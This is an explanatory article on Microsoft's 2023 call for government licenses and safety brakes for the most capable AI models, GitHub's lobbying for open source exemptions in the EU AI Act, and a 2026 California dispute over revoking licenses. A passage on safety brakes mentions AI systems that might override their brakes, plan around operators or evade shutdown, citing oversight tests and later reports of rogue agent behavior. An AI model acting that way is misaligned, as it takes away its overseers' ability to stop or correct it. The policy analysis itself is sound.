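# GitHub and Microsoft on AI regulation: open source exemptions and licenses for the most capable models

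## GitHub's place in Microsoft, and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI

GitHub is a website where programmers store, share and jointly develop software. Microsoft has owned it since 2018. In 2023 the two companies appeared to take different positions on regulating artificial intelligence (AI). Microsoft asked governments to license the most capable AI models, so that a company would need official permission before training or deploying one, and it endorsed a similar call from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. GitHub asked lawmakers in the European Union (EU) to shield open source developers from rules written for commercial products. Microsoft was also OpenAI's main investor and sold its models. Judging whose interests each proposal served requires knowing how closely GitHub was tied to Microsoft and what Microsoft stood to gain from OpenAI.

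### Open source, weights and foundation models

Software starts as source code, the text that programmers write. Copyright normally stops other people from copying or changing that text without the author's permission. An open source license gives everyone that permission in advance. Anyone may use, study, change and share the program, even for profit, if they follow the license's terms, such as crediting the author. Nobody has to apply for an open source license, whereas under Microsoft's proposal a company would have to get a license from the government before acting.

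AI models fit the open source tradition only partly, because programmers do not write out a model's behavior line by line. They write a training program, which uses a large body of text, images or other data to adjust millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the data well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware, or train it further for a new purpose, without asking the developer. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet, the model is closed. The developer can then charge for each use, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up most of that control, since it cannot recall the copies.

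An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. It may not be open source, because the developer may withhold the training data and code or forbid certain uses. People disagree about how much a developer must release for a model to count as open source. Tech Brew (2024) listed "what open-source AI even is" among the questions policymakers were struggling with.

A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are examples. The final text of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses the term "general-purpose AI model". Training a leading foundation model is expensive and few companies do it, but building on one is cheap. A single developer might download an open-weight model, adjust it to sort medical records and publish the result on GitHub for free. Lawmakers have to decide who in that chain has legal duties.

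### GitHub under Microsoft

GitHub is built around Git, a free program that records every change to a project's files. People who have never met can propose changes to the same code, and the project's maintainers accept or reject them. The site hosts a great deal of open source software, as well as private code belonging to companies, many of which pay for the service. When Microsoft (2018) announced on June 4 that it would buy GitHub, it reported more than 28 million developers on the site. By August 2025 there were over 150 million.

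Microsoft paid $7.5 billion in its own stock for GitHub. According to Axios' *GitHub CEO to step down* (2025), people saw the purchase mostly as a change of heart for a company that had once shunned open source. In its announcement, *Acquisition will empower developers, accelerate GitHub’s growth*, Microsoft promised that GitHub "will operate independently to provide an open platform for all developers". It also said developers could go on using whatever programming languages, tools and operating systems they liked.

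On a call with investors, Microsoft repeated the promise and gave its commercial reasons for the deal. It said its sales force and data centers would win GitHub more business customers, and GitHub would introduce Microsoft's developer tools to new audiences. The details Microsoft gave were about how the site would treat its users, and did not settle whether GitHub could take political positions different from Microsoft's.

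GitHub had its own policy staff. Shelley McKinley, its chief legal officer from 2021, was the most senior, and Tech Brew described representing open source developers to lawmakers as part of the job. Mike Linksvayer appears as Head of Developer Policy in OECD's *Mike Linksvayer* and as Vice President of Policy in Foundation for American Innovation's *Mike Linksvayer* (2025). Linksvayer had earlier held senior posts at Creative Commons, a nonprofit that writes standard licenses for sharing creative work. Peter Cihon, previously a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, led GitHub's work on AI and cybersecurity policy. Cihon then became a senior advisor at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to TechCongress' *Peter Cihon*.

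Whether these people answered to GitHub or to Microsoft is only partly documented. Before moving to GitHub, McKinley ran Microsoft's Technology and Corporate Responsibility group, whose work included responsible AI. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s Legal Group Reshuffling Creates New In-House Roles* (2021) treated the move as part of a reshuffle in Microsoft's legal department. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, headed that department and two years later presented the proposal for government licenses. In the same reshuffle, GitHub's general counsel, a longtime Microsoft lawyer, returned to Microsoft. Women's Forum's *Shelley McKinley* lists McKinley as both "Vice President of Microsoft" and chief legal officer of GitHub, and includes policy among the teams McKinley led.

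Neither account names McKinley's boss. Linksvayer and Cihon had GitHub titles and presumably reported up to McKinley, who was responsible for policy. So GitHub seems to have had a real policy team, with roots in the open source world, under an executive who belonged to both companies. Microsoft's lawyers very likely knew what GitHub was asking for in Brussels, but there is no evidence here that they directed it.

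GitHub also lobbied under its own name. It wrote in *How to get AI regulation right for open source* that it had campaigned on the AI Act since the bill was introduced in 2021. Its German subsidiary has been listed in the German parliament's lobbying register since May 2024. In the version of the entry in Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the subsidiary names one lobbyist, Felix Reda, lists open source AI as a particular focus, and declares that it lobbies solely in its own interest. It also reported zero euros and zero staff time for lobbying in 2024. The entry is therefore stronger evidence of a separate agenda than of significant spending.

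### The move into CoreAI

On August 11, 2025, GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, announced that he planned to leave and start another company. Microsoft chose not to replace him. Dohmke wrote in his farewell on GitHub's blog that GitHub would continue as part of CoreAI, the Microsoft division that builds its AI platform and developer tools. The head of CoreAI, Jay Parikh, divided the chief executive's duties in a memo that Axios obtained. Julia Liuson, who ran Microsoft's developer division, took charge of GitHub's revenue, engineering and support. GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, was to report to Asha Sharma, a Microsoft vice president for its AI platform.

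PPC Land treated this as the end of the 2018 pledge, which by its count had lasted seven years. The break was probably less sharp than that. Dohmke already reported to Liuson, and Liuson to Parikh, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft to integrate GitHub more closely with its CoreAI unit* (2025). Dohmke had also worked at Microsoft before becoming GitHub's chief executive in 2021, and had helped run the acquisition. GitHub did lose a chief executive who could speak for it alone, as Dohmke had done in Brussels on the AI Act. But that happened two years after the 2023 proposals, so the reorganization cannot explain why those proposals differed.

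In late 2026 GitHub still has its own name, blog and executives, but several of its leaders have jobs that span both companies. Kyle Daigle, its chief operating officer, also leads developer marketing for all of Microsoft, according to Latent Space's *GitHub's plan for Agents* (2026) in June and Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) in October. In June GitHub was dealing with outages and a shortage of capacity, and by October it was about 60% of the way through moving its systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Parikh (2026), the head of Microsoft's CoreAI, wrote the main announcement for GitHub's annual conference later that month, *GitHub Universe 2026*, which set out the vision for the product. Microsoft also counts GitHub's cloud services under "Azure and other cloud services" in its annual report to US regulators, *Form 10-K* (2026).

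### The OpenAI partnership from 2019 to 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and soon needed more computing power than donations could buy. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in it and became its exclusive cloud provider. Much of that money could return to Microsoft because OpenAI spent heavily on Azure to train its models. Microsoft also gained a way to turn those models into products.

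In May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had built for OpenAI alone. It had more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. That September Microsoft obtained an exclusive license to GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time. The license was a commercial contract between the two companies, not a government or open source license. Other customers could send text to GPT-3 and get text back, but only Microsoft could have the model itself.

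Microsoft invested in OpenAI again in 2021. In January 2023 it announced a third investment, which it described as worth multiple billions of dollars. Press reports put the amount at $10 billion. Four months later Microsoft published its proposal for government licenses. It committed a total of $13 billion to OpenAI and had paid $11.7 billion of that by the end of 2025, according to Game Industry Library's summary of a quarterly filing.

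Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to other businesses through an Azure service that it announced in November 2021 and opened to general use in January 2023. Customers pay to send requests to models that run on Microsoft's servers, but do not receive the weights.

OpenAI's technology also reached users through GitHub, which in June 2021 previewed Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Copilot ran on Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public code, including code from GitHub. A year later GitHub began charging individuals $10 a month for Copilot, with free access for students and for the maintainers of popular open source projects.

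GitHub is more than the open source side of Microsoft. By 2023 it was selling subscriptions to Copilot, which used a closed model that OpenAI had built partly from the work of GitHub's users. Copilot depended on OpenAI for its models then, but that dependence has since weakened. A notice beside GitHub's *When chat is the wrong UI* offers Copilot users Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and GitHub has also added Kimi K2.7 Code, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

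### The agreements of October 2025 and April 2026

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI finished converting its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation kept control. OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft announced a new agreement the same day. PPC Land reported that the agreement left Microsoft with roughly 27% of the new company, worth about $135 billion. Microsoft's share had been 32.5% before OpenAI's recent funding rounds.

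Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025) reports that this access would cover even artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most human work, and that an independent panel would have to verify AGI's arrival. OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, the first chance to supply any new computing OpenAI needed, according to Catenaa's *Microsoft Announces 27% Stake In OpenAI Valued At $135Bn* (2025). The agreement also let OpenAI release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria.

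Six months later the companies loosened the arrangement. Under the amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider, although Azure remains its primary cloud and normally gets new products first. Microsoft may still use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but its commercial license is no longer exclusive. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share through 2030, at the same percentage and up to a fixed total, regardless of how far OpenAI's technology advances.

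The April announcement describes Microsoft as "a major shareholder" but gives no percentage. The figure of about 27% is for the end of 2025, and OpenAI has raised more money since then. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the new funding did not change the terms between them. But new shares usually dilute existing owners, so Microsoft's percentage may now be lower.

### What Microsoft earns from each side

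OpenAI has become one of Microsoft's largest sources of revenue. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 30, 2026, including revenue-share payments, according to its annual filing, cited by Prior (2026) in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. That was about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue of more than $331 billion. In the following quarter, revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion, or about 11% of the total. That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licensing and Surface devices, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

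These sums are revenue, not profit, and Microsoft has to pay for the data centers behind them. They are also a poor guide to its motives in 2023, when it had only just made its biggest investment and most of the return was still to come. But it was already clear that Microsoft gained when OpenAI grew and when businesses paid to use closed models on Azure.

Microsoft also made money from GitHub. Companies pay to keep their code there and programmers subscribe to Copilot, and both have more reason to do so if the world's open source projects are on the same site. A law that made people afraid to publish AI code or model weights would have threatened that business, even if it did not affect OpenAI.

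## Microsoft's proposal for government licenses and safety brakes

Microsoft published its proposal on May 25, 2023, the week after Altman had asked the US Congress to license the most capable AI models. *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023) made five recommendations to governments, two of which called for substantial new law. One would require safety brakes on AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The other would require government licenses for a small number of highly capable models, whatever people used them for.

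The other three recommendations were milder. Smith wanted governments to build on an existing US framework for managing AI risk, to give academics and nonprofits better access to AI, and to work with companies on social problems.

Safety brakes and government licenses are separate requirements in Microsoft's proposal, although both rely on licensed data centers. A fairly simple system that ran a city's water supply could need a brake even if it contained no highly capable model, while a highly capable model used only to draft marketing copy would need a license but no brake.

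### Safety brakes for critical infrastructure

Smith took the idea of safety brakes from elevators. In 1854 the inventor Elisha Otis cut the cable of an elevator in front of a crowd in New York, and a brake caught the car. City codes later required such brakes. Smith argued that governments should similarly let people use AI but require a reliable way to stop it.

The requirement would not cover everything a power company does with AI. Smith left out low-risk tools such as customer service agents, and suggested starting with systems that meet all four of these criteria:

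- They take decisions or actions that affect large networked systems.
- They process or direct physical inputs and outputs.
- They operate autonomously or semi-autonomously.
- They pose a significant risk of large-scale physical, economic or environmental harm.

Governments would then take four steps:

1. Define the class of high-risk systems that need brakes.
2. Require developers to design the brakes in. A system should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or shut down if it behaves in ways nobody intended.
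3. Make sure that operators test and monitor each system in the setting where they use it.
4. Allow these systems to run only in data centers that hold a government license.

The fourth step would require a data center operator seeking a license to have its own way to intervene if the brake inside the application failed. A power company could build its own data center and apply for a license instead of renting space from Microsoft or another large cloud provider.

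Smith raised the objection that a system more capable than people might override its brakes, or predict its operators' responses and plan around them. In reply, he cited tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude by the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group. The center had tested whether the models could evade human oversight and become hard to shut down, and concluded that neither was capable enough. This was reasonable evidence in May 2023, but it left the problem unsolved for later models, as Smith more or less conceded by calling for further research and for rules that would "get ahead of the future".

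Those test results are now badly out of date. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that by October 2026 companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had started to disclose rogue behavior by AI agents. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, now assesses the capabilities and risks of major models before release.

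The brake in the data center looks like the more robust of the two, because an operator can cut off power or network access even if the AI system does not respond to commands. But this would not help if the system, or a thief, had already copied the model's weights elsewhere. The elevator comparison also hides the fact that a power grid still needs something to run it after its AI controller shuts down, whereas a stopped elevator is safe. Smith wanted operators to be able to prove that people could stay in control at all times, but left open how they would do it.

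### The licensing scheme, layer by layer

Smith endorsed Altman's call for government licenses and supported a new regulator to issue them. Microsoft offered to help governments decide which models would need licenses, write the license conditions and enforce them.

Smith proposed different rules for each of three layers of the technology. The top layer is applications, the programs that people use, such as ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot. The middle layer is the models that produce the output, and the bottom layer is the data centers that train and run the models.

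For applications, Smith mostly wanted governments to enforce the laws they already had. For example, banks may not discriminate by race when they grant mortgages, whether or not they use AI. Regulators would need more staff who understood AI. Building an application on someone else's model would not by itself require a government license.

Highly capable models would face much stricter rules. Smith expected the conditions for a government license to include:

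- advance notice to the regulator of large training runs;
- a comprehensive risk assessment, focused on dangerous or breakthrough capabilities;
- extensive testing before release, by experts inside and outside the company;
- controls on deployment, depending on the level of risk and on how well users and regulators could manage whatever risk remained;
- monitoring after release, to check that the safeguards worked and that people still controlled the model.

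Developers would also have to tell the regulator promptly about anything that affected safety or security. Because models cross borders easily, Smith wanted the scheme to support cooperation between countries with similar goals.

Microsoft proposed that the government license data centers, partly because they offered a practical means of enforcement. Training a highly capable model takes many specialized chips, which are harder to hide than a file of weights. An operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and perhaps comply with export controls. It might also have to report any customer whose computing use looked like a large training run. These rules would have applied to Microsoft's own data centers, including the one in Iowa that it had built for OpenAI.

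Some of these duties came from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. Smith extended this to "KY3C", which stood for knowing one's cloud, customers and content. To know their cloud, developers of powerful models would have to use only licensed data centers. For sensitive uses, the company that dealt directly with a customer would have to know who that customer was. The content duty would require labels telling the public when AI had made or altered a video or audio recording.

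### Which models would need a government license

Smith wanted to regulate only the few models at or near the limit of current ability and leave alone "the rich ecosystem of AI models that exists today", so that most AI developers would not need official permission. How much this protected smaller developers depended on where governments set the threshold, for which Smith gave no figure.

The paper instead described two kinds of threshold. Governments would begin with a compute threshold, requiring a license for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. They would then move "in short order" to a capability threshold, based on what a model could do in areas that matter for safety and security.

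Smith acknowledged the weakness of the first measure, compute, and did not claim that it would be a lasting measure by itself. Compute is only a proxy for ability, and better training methods produce the same ability with less of it. If such improvements halved the compute needed every year, a developer could match a 2023 model in 2026 with an eighth of the compute, and a fixed threshold would miss the new model. Lowering the threshold each year would catch that model, but it would also cover more and more developers, including some from the ecosystem that Smith meant to spare.

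The capability threshold has a different problem, which the paper does not resolve. Developers cannot test a model's capabilities before training it, though they can estimate how much computation the training will use. Smith acknowledged that larger models had gained abilities their developers had not predicted, and that Microsoft had sometimes learned a model's limits only by releasing it to some users. A capability threshold could therefore work for a license to deploy a model, but a license to train one would still need a measure available in advance. Compute is the obvious candidate, so it would probably have stayed in the scheme for longer than "in short order" suggests.

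The term "open source" appears on only two pages of the paper, both outside the part on licensing. In a passage about academic research, Smith called new, smaller open source models important but said that other research would need more computing power. The second mention concerns the open source communities that help improve Microsoft's own tools for responsible AI.

Smith called weights the "crown jewels" of highly capable models and warned that anyone with access could easily move them between countries. He said many experts believed that secrecy about weights would be essential for security, and he acknowledged a tension with transparency. The licensing scheme also assumed a closed model. A chart in the paper shows the regulator licensing deployment "for permitted uses in a licensed AI data center", a condition that a developer could not meet after publishing its weights. Smith did not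 say whether there would be any exception.

### The proposal in Brussels and Washington, 2023

Five weeks later Smith presented the proposal in a speech in Brussels, where EU lawmakers were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. He discussed how Microsoft's ideas might fit with the act and what the company hoped to see in the final version, according to Fortune's *The atom bomb or the airliner* (2023).

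In the written version, *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, published on June 29, Smith asked the EU for less than he had asked of governments in general in the May paper. In May, he had written that highly capable models would require "new regulations and licensing". The corresponding sentence in the June post mentions only "new regulations". Later in the post, he proposed a voluntary code for the G7 group of large economies, whose members would then write it into their national systems. The code would include government licenses for models and safety brakes.

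Microsoft still favored government licenses, but this post did not ask the EU to put them in the AI Act. This matters when comparing Microsoft with GitHub, which was lobbying on the act itself. Smith did support obligations in the act for "a defined class of highly capable foundation models", but did not mention open source.

On July 26, 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared good practice on the most capable models. The forum was voluntary and could not grant or refuse government licenses. A coalition that included GitHub published its paper on open source and the AI Act the same day, but the timing is not evidence that either group was responding to the other.

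Microsoft had also just signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House, but it did not treat them as a substitute for law. On September 12, Smith testified to a US Senate subcommittee about Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley's framework for government licenses under an independent oversight body. *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023), his written testimony, supported the approach and repeated most of the May proposal, including the brakes, the licensed data centers and KY3C.

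The first of two changes was that open source now appeared in the discussion of licensing. Smith listed "the impact to open source models" among the consequences that Congress should consider deeply, along with the need to keep fostering open source development. He proposed no exemption and didn't suggest how to limit the impact, but he did acknowledge that government licenses could affect open source developers, which the May paper had not done. GitHub's campaign may have influenced this change, although nothing in the testimony shows that.

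The second change was that Smith stated the conditions less firmly. In May, he called monitoring after release "essential". In September, he said it "may also help" and that a licensing scheme "may require" advance notice of training runs and risk assessments. This is probably due in part to the ordinary caution of a witness commenting on someone else's bill. Smith also narrowed the safety brakes a little, suggesting that regulators might focus at first on highly capable systems that met the four criteria.

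### From licenses to sign-off, 2025 and 2026

Smith appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025, alongside Altman and the heads of two other technology companies. A photo caption in Knapp's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) describes the executives as bringing a wish list, topped by the removal of regulation that they said held back their growth. Fortune (2025) described a change "at least in tone" for some of them, contrasting it with Altman's 2023 testimony and Smith's earlier praise for Washington State's facial recognition law. Both accounts describe several people at once, so they are weak evidence that Smith had given up on government licenses, but they suggest that licensing was no longer what the industry most wanted from Congress.

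A year later the US government began to intervene in model releases anyway. In June 2026, citing a cybersecurity risk, the Commerce Department invoked its export-control powers to have two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, withdrawn around the world. Officials then pressed OpenAI to delay the public launch of GPT-5.6. Stan (2026) reported in *Brad Smith* that both restrictions had eased by July 9. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), the government gave both companies' latest models the go-ahead before wide release.

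Smith agreed that Washington had been right to act on the concern about Fable 5 but objected to its method. *The problem with US AI policy* (Nusca, 2026) quotes an interview in which he said, "Everyone is reluctant to say there should be regulation," but argued that companies already faced "regulation without transparent or complete rules". Officials were in effect deciding when some highly capable models could go on sale, much as Microsoft had proposed in 2023, but without a licensing law that told companies the conditions in advance.

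Smith gave a fuller list of requests in a BBC interview released on October 11, 2026. *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) described three measures.

The first was an emergency brake, which would now cover AI that controls autonomous devices as well as critical infrastructure. As in 2023, the company running the model would have one brake, and the cloud infrastructure beneath it would have another. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also urged an emergency brake, according to *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI* (Leong, 2026).

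The second measure was a legal duty to write incident reports. If an AI agent broke into someone's systems, the victim would have a right to know, as people often do after a data breach. The 2023 paper had asked developers to share safety information with their regulator, but had not proposed a duty to inform victims.

The third measure, which Smith called the biggest and most important, concerned whether government evaluators should approve frontier models (the most capable ones) before release. Smith compared this to inspecting milk and certifying passenger aircraft. Smith considered voluntary pledges a good step but no longer enough.

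Microsoft has dropped the word "license", but it may not have dropped the idea. If a company could not release a model until a government evaluator approved it, the company would in effect need a license to deploy the model. The 2026 list is narrower than the 2023 scheme because it omits official permission to train a model and licenses for data centers. However, an interview is unlikely to set out a complete policy, so Smith may still favor those measures.

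The proposal's effect also depends on what "sign off" means. The Express Tribune refers to independent evaluators who could "vet" new developments, which might mean that they could block a release or only that they would have to publish their findings. Smith wanted Britain to lead because of the technical ability of its AI Security Institute, but the institute currently sees models before release only because their developers have agreed to it. The British government has said it would consider regulating advanced models if this arrangement proved insufficient.

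## GitHub's case for an open source exemption

Microsoft's proposal for government licenses concerned a handful of companies. GitHub started lobbying earlier, on behalf of a much larger group, the people who publish AI code and models under open source licenses. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then each prepared changes before negotiating a final text.

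The Commission's draft mainly regulated AI systems that were sold or put to use, so it would have had little effect on a developer who only shared a model. In 2022 the Council started adding duties for "general purpose" AI, and its draft expressly included models released as open source software.

### The position paper of October 2022

GitHub's *EU AI Act* (2022), a position paper dated October 20, proposed wording for five changes. Its central claim was that a model is not an AI system. GitHub described six layers of software, from the tools that manage the computers up to the interface people see. The trained model is one layer, and it does nothing for a user until someone adds software to run it. GitHub therefore wanted the act to state that code and pre-trained models "incapable of producing outputs directly" were not AI systems.

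The distinction between publishing weights and providing a system is clear in law but small in practice. Software for running common models is free, so a person with the weights can often have a working system the same day. The distinction also favored open release, because a company that sells access to a closed model runs the extra software itself and so provides a system, while a developer who only publishes weights does not.

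GitHub also wanted to protect itself. The Council's draft defined a distributor as anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who made an AI system available on the EU market, even for free. GitHub compared hosting platforms to logistics companies that carry components between businesses. If lawmakers rejected that comparison, GitHub might have legal duties over its users' AI projects.

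Two more changes would have exempted the sharing of open source code and models as research and development, and deleted a clause that applied the new duties to models that others would train further. The fifth would have placed the duties on whoever put an open source system into service. Under GitHub's wording, the exemption would have ended once someone supplied the system for a high-risk use, even for free, or took payment for the system or for technical support. The original developer would not have had to help the company that built the product.

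In 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, GitHub thought that a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, was adequate for general-purpose models. It did not suggest stricter treatment for unusually capable models. The directive would have made it easier for injured people to sue, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025, so this part of GitHub's argument no longer holds.

In February 2023, Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, called on policymakers in Brussels to exempt open source developers from the act. In July, McKinley published an article on protecting open source as other governments took up AI policy. GitHub said it had asked Parliament for a "tailored exemption" that took account of the risks of some AI systems.

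### Article 28b and the coalition paper

Parliament's position, adopted in June 2023, gave GitHub part of what it wanted. The preamble would have exempted open source components that nobody supplied commercially, and it stated that hosting them in a public repository did not put them on the market. But Parliament excluded foundation models from the exemption.

Article 28b then set duties for developers of all foundation models, including those under open source licenses. They would have to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, check their training data, and test for performance and safety. They would also have to measure energy use, write technical documentation and keep it for ten years, run a quality management system, and register the model in an EU database. Developers of generative models would have further duties, including publishing a summary of the copyrighted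 material used in training.

EleutherAI, GitHub and four other organizations (2023) responded to this draft on July 26 in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. The other four were Creative Commons; Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models; LAION, a nonprofit that publishes training data; and Open Future, a European policy group. EleutherAI is a research group that began as a community of volunteers building open language models.

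The signatories showed that large companies were a minority of those the act could affect. Of the 20 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub, individuals owned nine, academic organizations and startups nine, and large technology companies two. Several hundred open models already met the draft's definition of a foundation model.

They thought that volunteers would be unable to comply with four of the duties:

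- A quality management system usually presupposes a finished product with known standards, and staff who understand both the law and the technology. A volunteer project often has neither.
- The duty to involve independent experts might mean hiring outside auditors, which is expensive. The signatories added that outsiders can already examine an open model more easily than a closed one.
- Open projects often train on borrowed computers, and only the owner of the machines can accurately log the resources they use.
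- It was unclear who would keep the documentation for ten years. EleutherAI had worked for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

The objections to quality management and ten years of records seem strong, because an open source project may have no organization to carry out either duty. Resource logging looks easier to fix, since the law could let developers rely on figures from the computer's owner. On auditors, the signatories showed that outsiders could inspect an open model, but this does not guarantee that anyone competent will do so before release.

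The coalition made five recommendations:

1. Define "AI component", a term that Parliament had used without explaining.
2. State clearly that developing open source components together, and sharing them in public repositories, does not bring developers under the act.
3. Support a new AI Office that would coordinate national regulators and consult open source developers.
4. Let researchers carry out limited tests in real-world conditions, including public demonstrations of their models.
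5. Set requirements for foundation models in proportion to their use and to the way people develop them.

The fifth recommendation is the largest change from 2022. GitHub accepted baseline duties on risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and transparency for all foundation models put into service or placed on the market. The coalition kept the clause on independent experts in this baseline, despite its worry about the cost of auditors.

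The remaining duties would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or reached a threshold meriting more scrutiny. The AI Office would set the threshold and review it periodically, but the coalition didn't suggest a number. Article 28b's broad duty to test for performance, safety and cybersecurity would therefore apply only to these models, as would the duties on quality management and energy measurement.

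The coalition did not ask for a blanket exemption, but its proposal had a large gap. The baseline applied only when somebody put a model into service or on the market, and the second recommendation said that sharing a model in a public repository did neither. Together, they would impose no duties on a developer who published powerful weights for free and never ran the model for anyone else. The signatories may have expected the threshold to cover such a model, but they did not say so.

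That gap matters because anyone who can download a model can misuse it, and there may then be nobody to hold responsible. The coalition argued that responsibility should fall on whoever deploys the model. A manufacturer that builds an open source component into a product must make the product comply, and the coalition agreed that people who deployed banned or high-risk systems should be covered even if they did so for free. It also called for clear liability when AI causes harm.

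One of the coalition's examples shows how this would work. Lensa, a commercial app that used the openly available image model Stable Diffusion to turn users' photos into illustrations, produced sexualized images of women. A reporter was able to trace the problem to specific pictures in the training data because LAION had published the data. The company behind the app could also be identified and held to account. This argument is much weaker for a criminal who downloads a model's weights and runs them at home. Ordinary law still applies to that person, but the police may never find them, and the developer cannot cut off their access.

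### What the final AI Act gave open source developers

The act became law in 2024 with two open source provisions. One of them, Article 2(12), exempts AI systems released under free and open source licenses. The exemption does not apply to high-risk systems, banned uses, or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots and generators of fake images. This is close to what GitHub requested in 2022, although GitHub had not asked for the transparency exception.

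Article 2(12) does not free the developers of general-purpose AI models (foundation models). Article 53 gives those developers four basic duties:

- write technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Article 53(2) exempts developers from the duties to document a model and provide information to companies if they release the model under a free and open source license and publish its weights and details of its architecture and use. They must still meet the duties on copyright and training data. Quality management, which the coalition had called the biggest obstacle, is not among the basic duties for any general-purpose model.

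Developers lose the relief in Article 53(2) if their model poses "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not the weights are public.

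This compute threshold was high enough to spare the projects the coalition described. BLOOM, an open language model built by more than a thousand researchers, has 176 billion weights and was trained on about 366 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so BLOOM needed about 4 × 10^23 operations, or one twenty-fifth of the threshold. Meta, which could afford lawyers and auditors, reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for its largest Llama 3.1 model, well above the threshold.

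The coalition got its two tiers but lost the argument that publishing a model does not put it on the market. The act's preamble lists direct download as one way of placing a general-purpose model on the market. Lawmakers also wrote in the preamble that sharing a component through an open repository does not by itself count as making money from it, which helps preserve the exemption for developers who share their work on GitHub.

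The basic duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. In July, the Commission had issued guidelines in which it interpreted the exemption narrowly. A license that allows only research or noncommercial use does not qualify, nor does one that restricts companies above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licenses did. But the guidelines also helped people who adapt existing models. Those people generally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, known as the Digital Omnibus, would mainly delay the rules for high-risk systems and would not change Articles 2(12) and 53(2).

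### The 2026 dispute over license revocation in California

GitHub's next big argument about open source and AI law was over what happens after a developer has licensed a system to others. In this dispute, developers rather than governments grant the licenses. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of AI systems that make images, video or audio to embed hidden labels in the output that identify the system, so that people can check whether a picture is real.

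Someone who obtains an AI system may alter it so that it stops adding labels. Under the version of the act that took effect in August 2026, a developer who knew of such a change had to revoke the license within 96 hours, according to the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*. A bill to amend the act, SB 1000, would have shortened the deadline to 72 hours and barred the licensee from using or sharing any copy. It would also have removed a threshold of one million monthly users, extending the act to small developers.

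In June 2026 GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, in asking for changes. Its main argument was that open source licenses are perpetual and irrevocable. Programmers build on each other's work because they know the original author cannot later withdraw permission. If the law forced authors to withdraw it, anyone downstream might have to worry about code they already depended on. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, also described this permanence as a basic feature of open source software, though not in connection with this clause.

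GitHub also thought revocation was unnecessary, because the act already covered developers who modify and deploy an AI system. As an alternative, it pointed to the EU's code of practice on labeling AI content. Under that code, according to GitHub, open source developers do enough if they describe good practice for later users in their documentation.

Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, replied on July 3 that GitHub had misdescribed how these licenses work (*GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, 2026). He first argued that the dispute was moot because none of the AI systems in wide use was open source, and GitHub had not named one whose release the law would prevent.

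Kühn then discussed the two main kinds of open source license, starting with permissive licenses, such as the MIT license, which place few conditions on users. Kühn agreed that these licenses are irrevocable but pointed out that they let a distributor add terms. Microsoft could release all of GitHub Copilot under the MIT license with an extra term that satisfied California.

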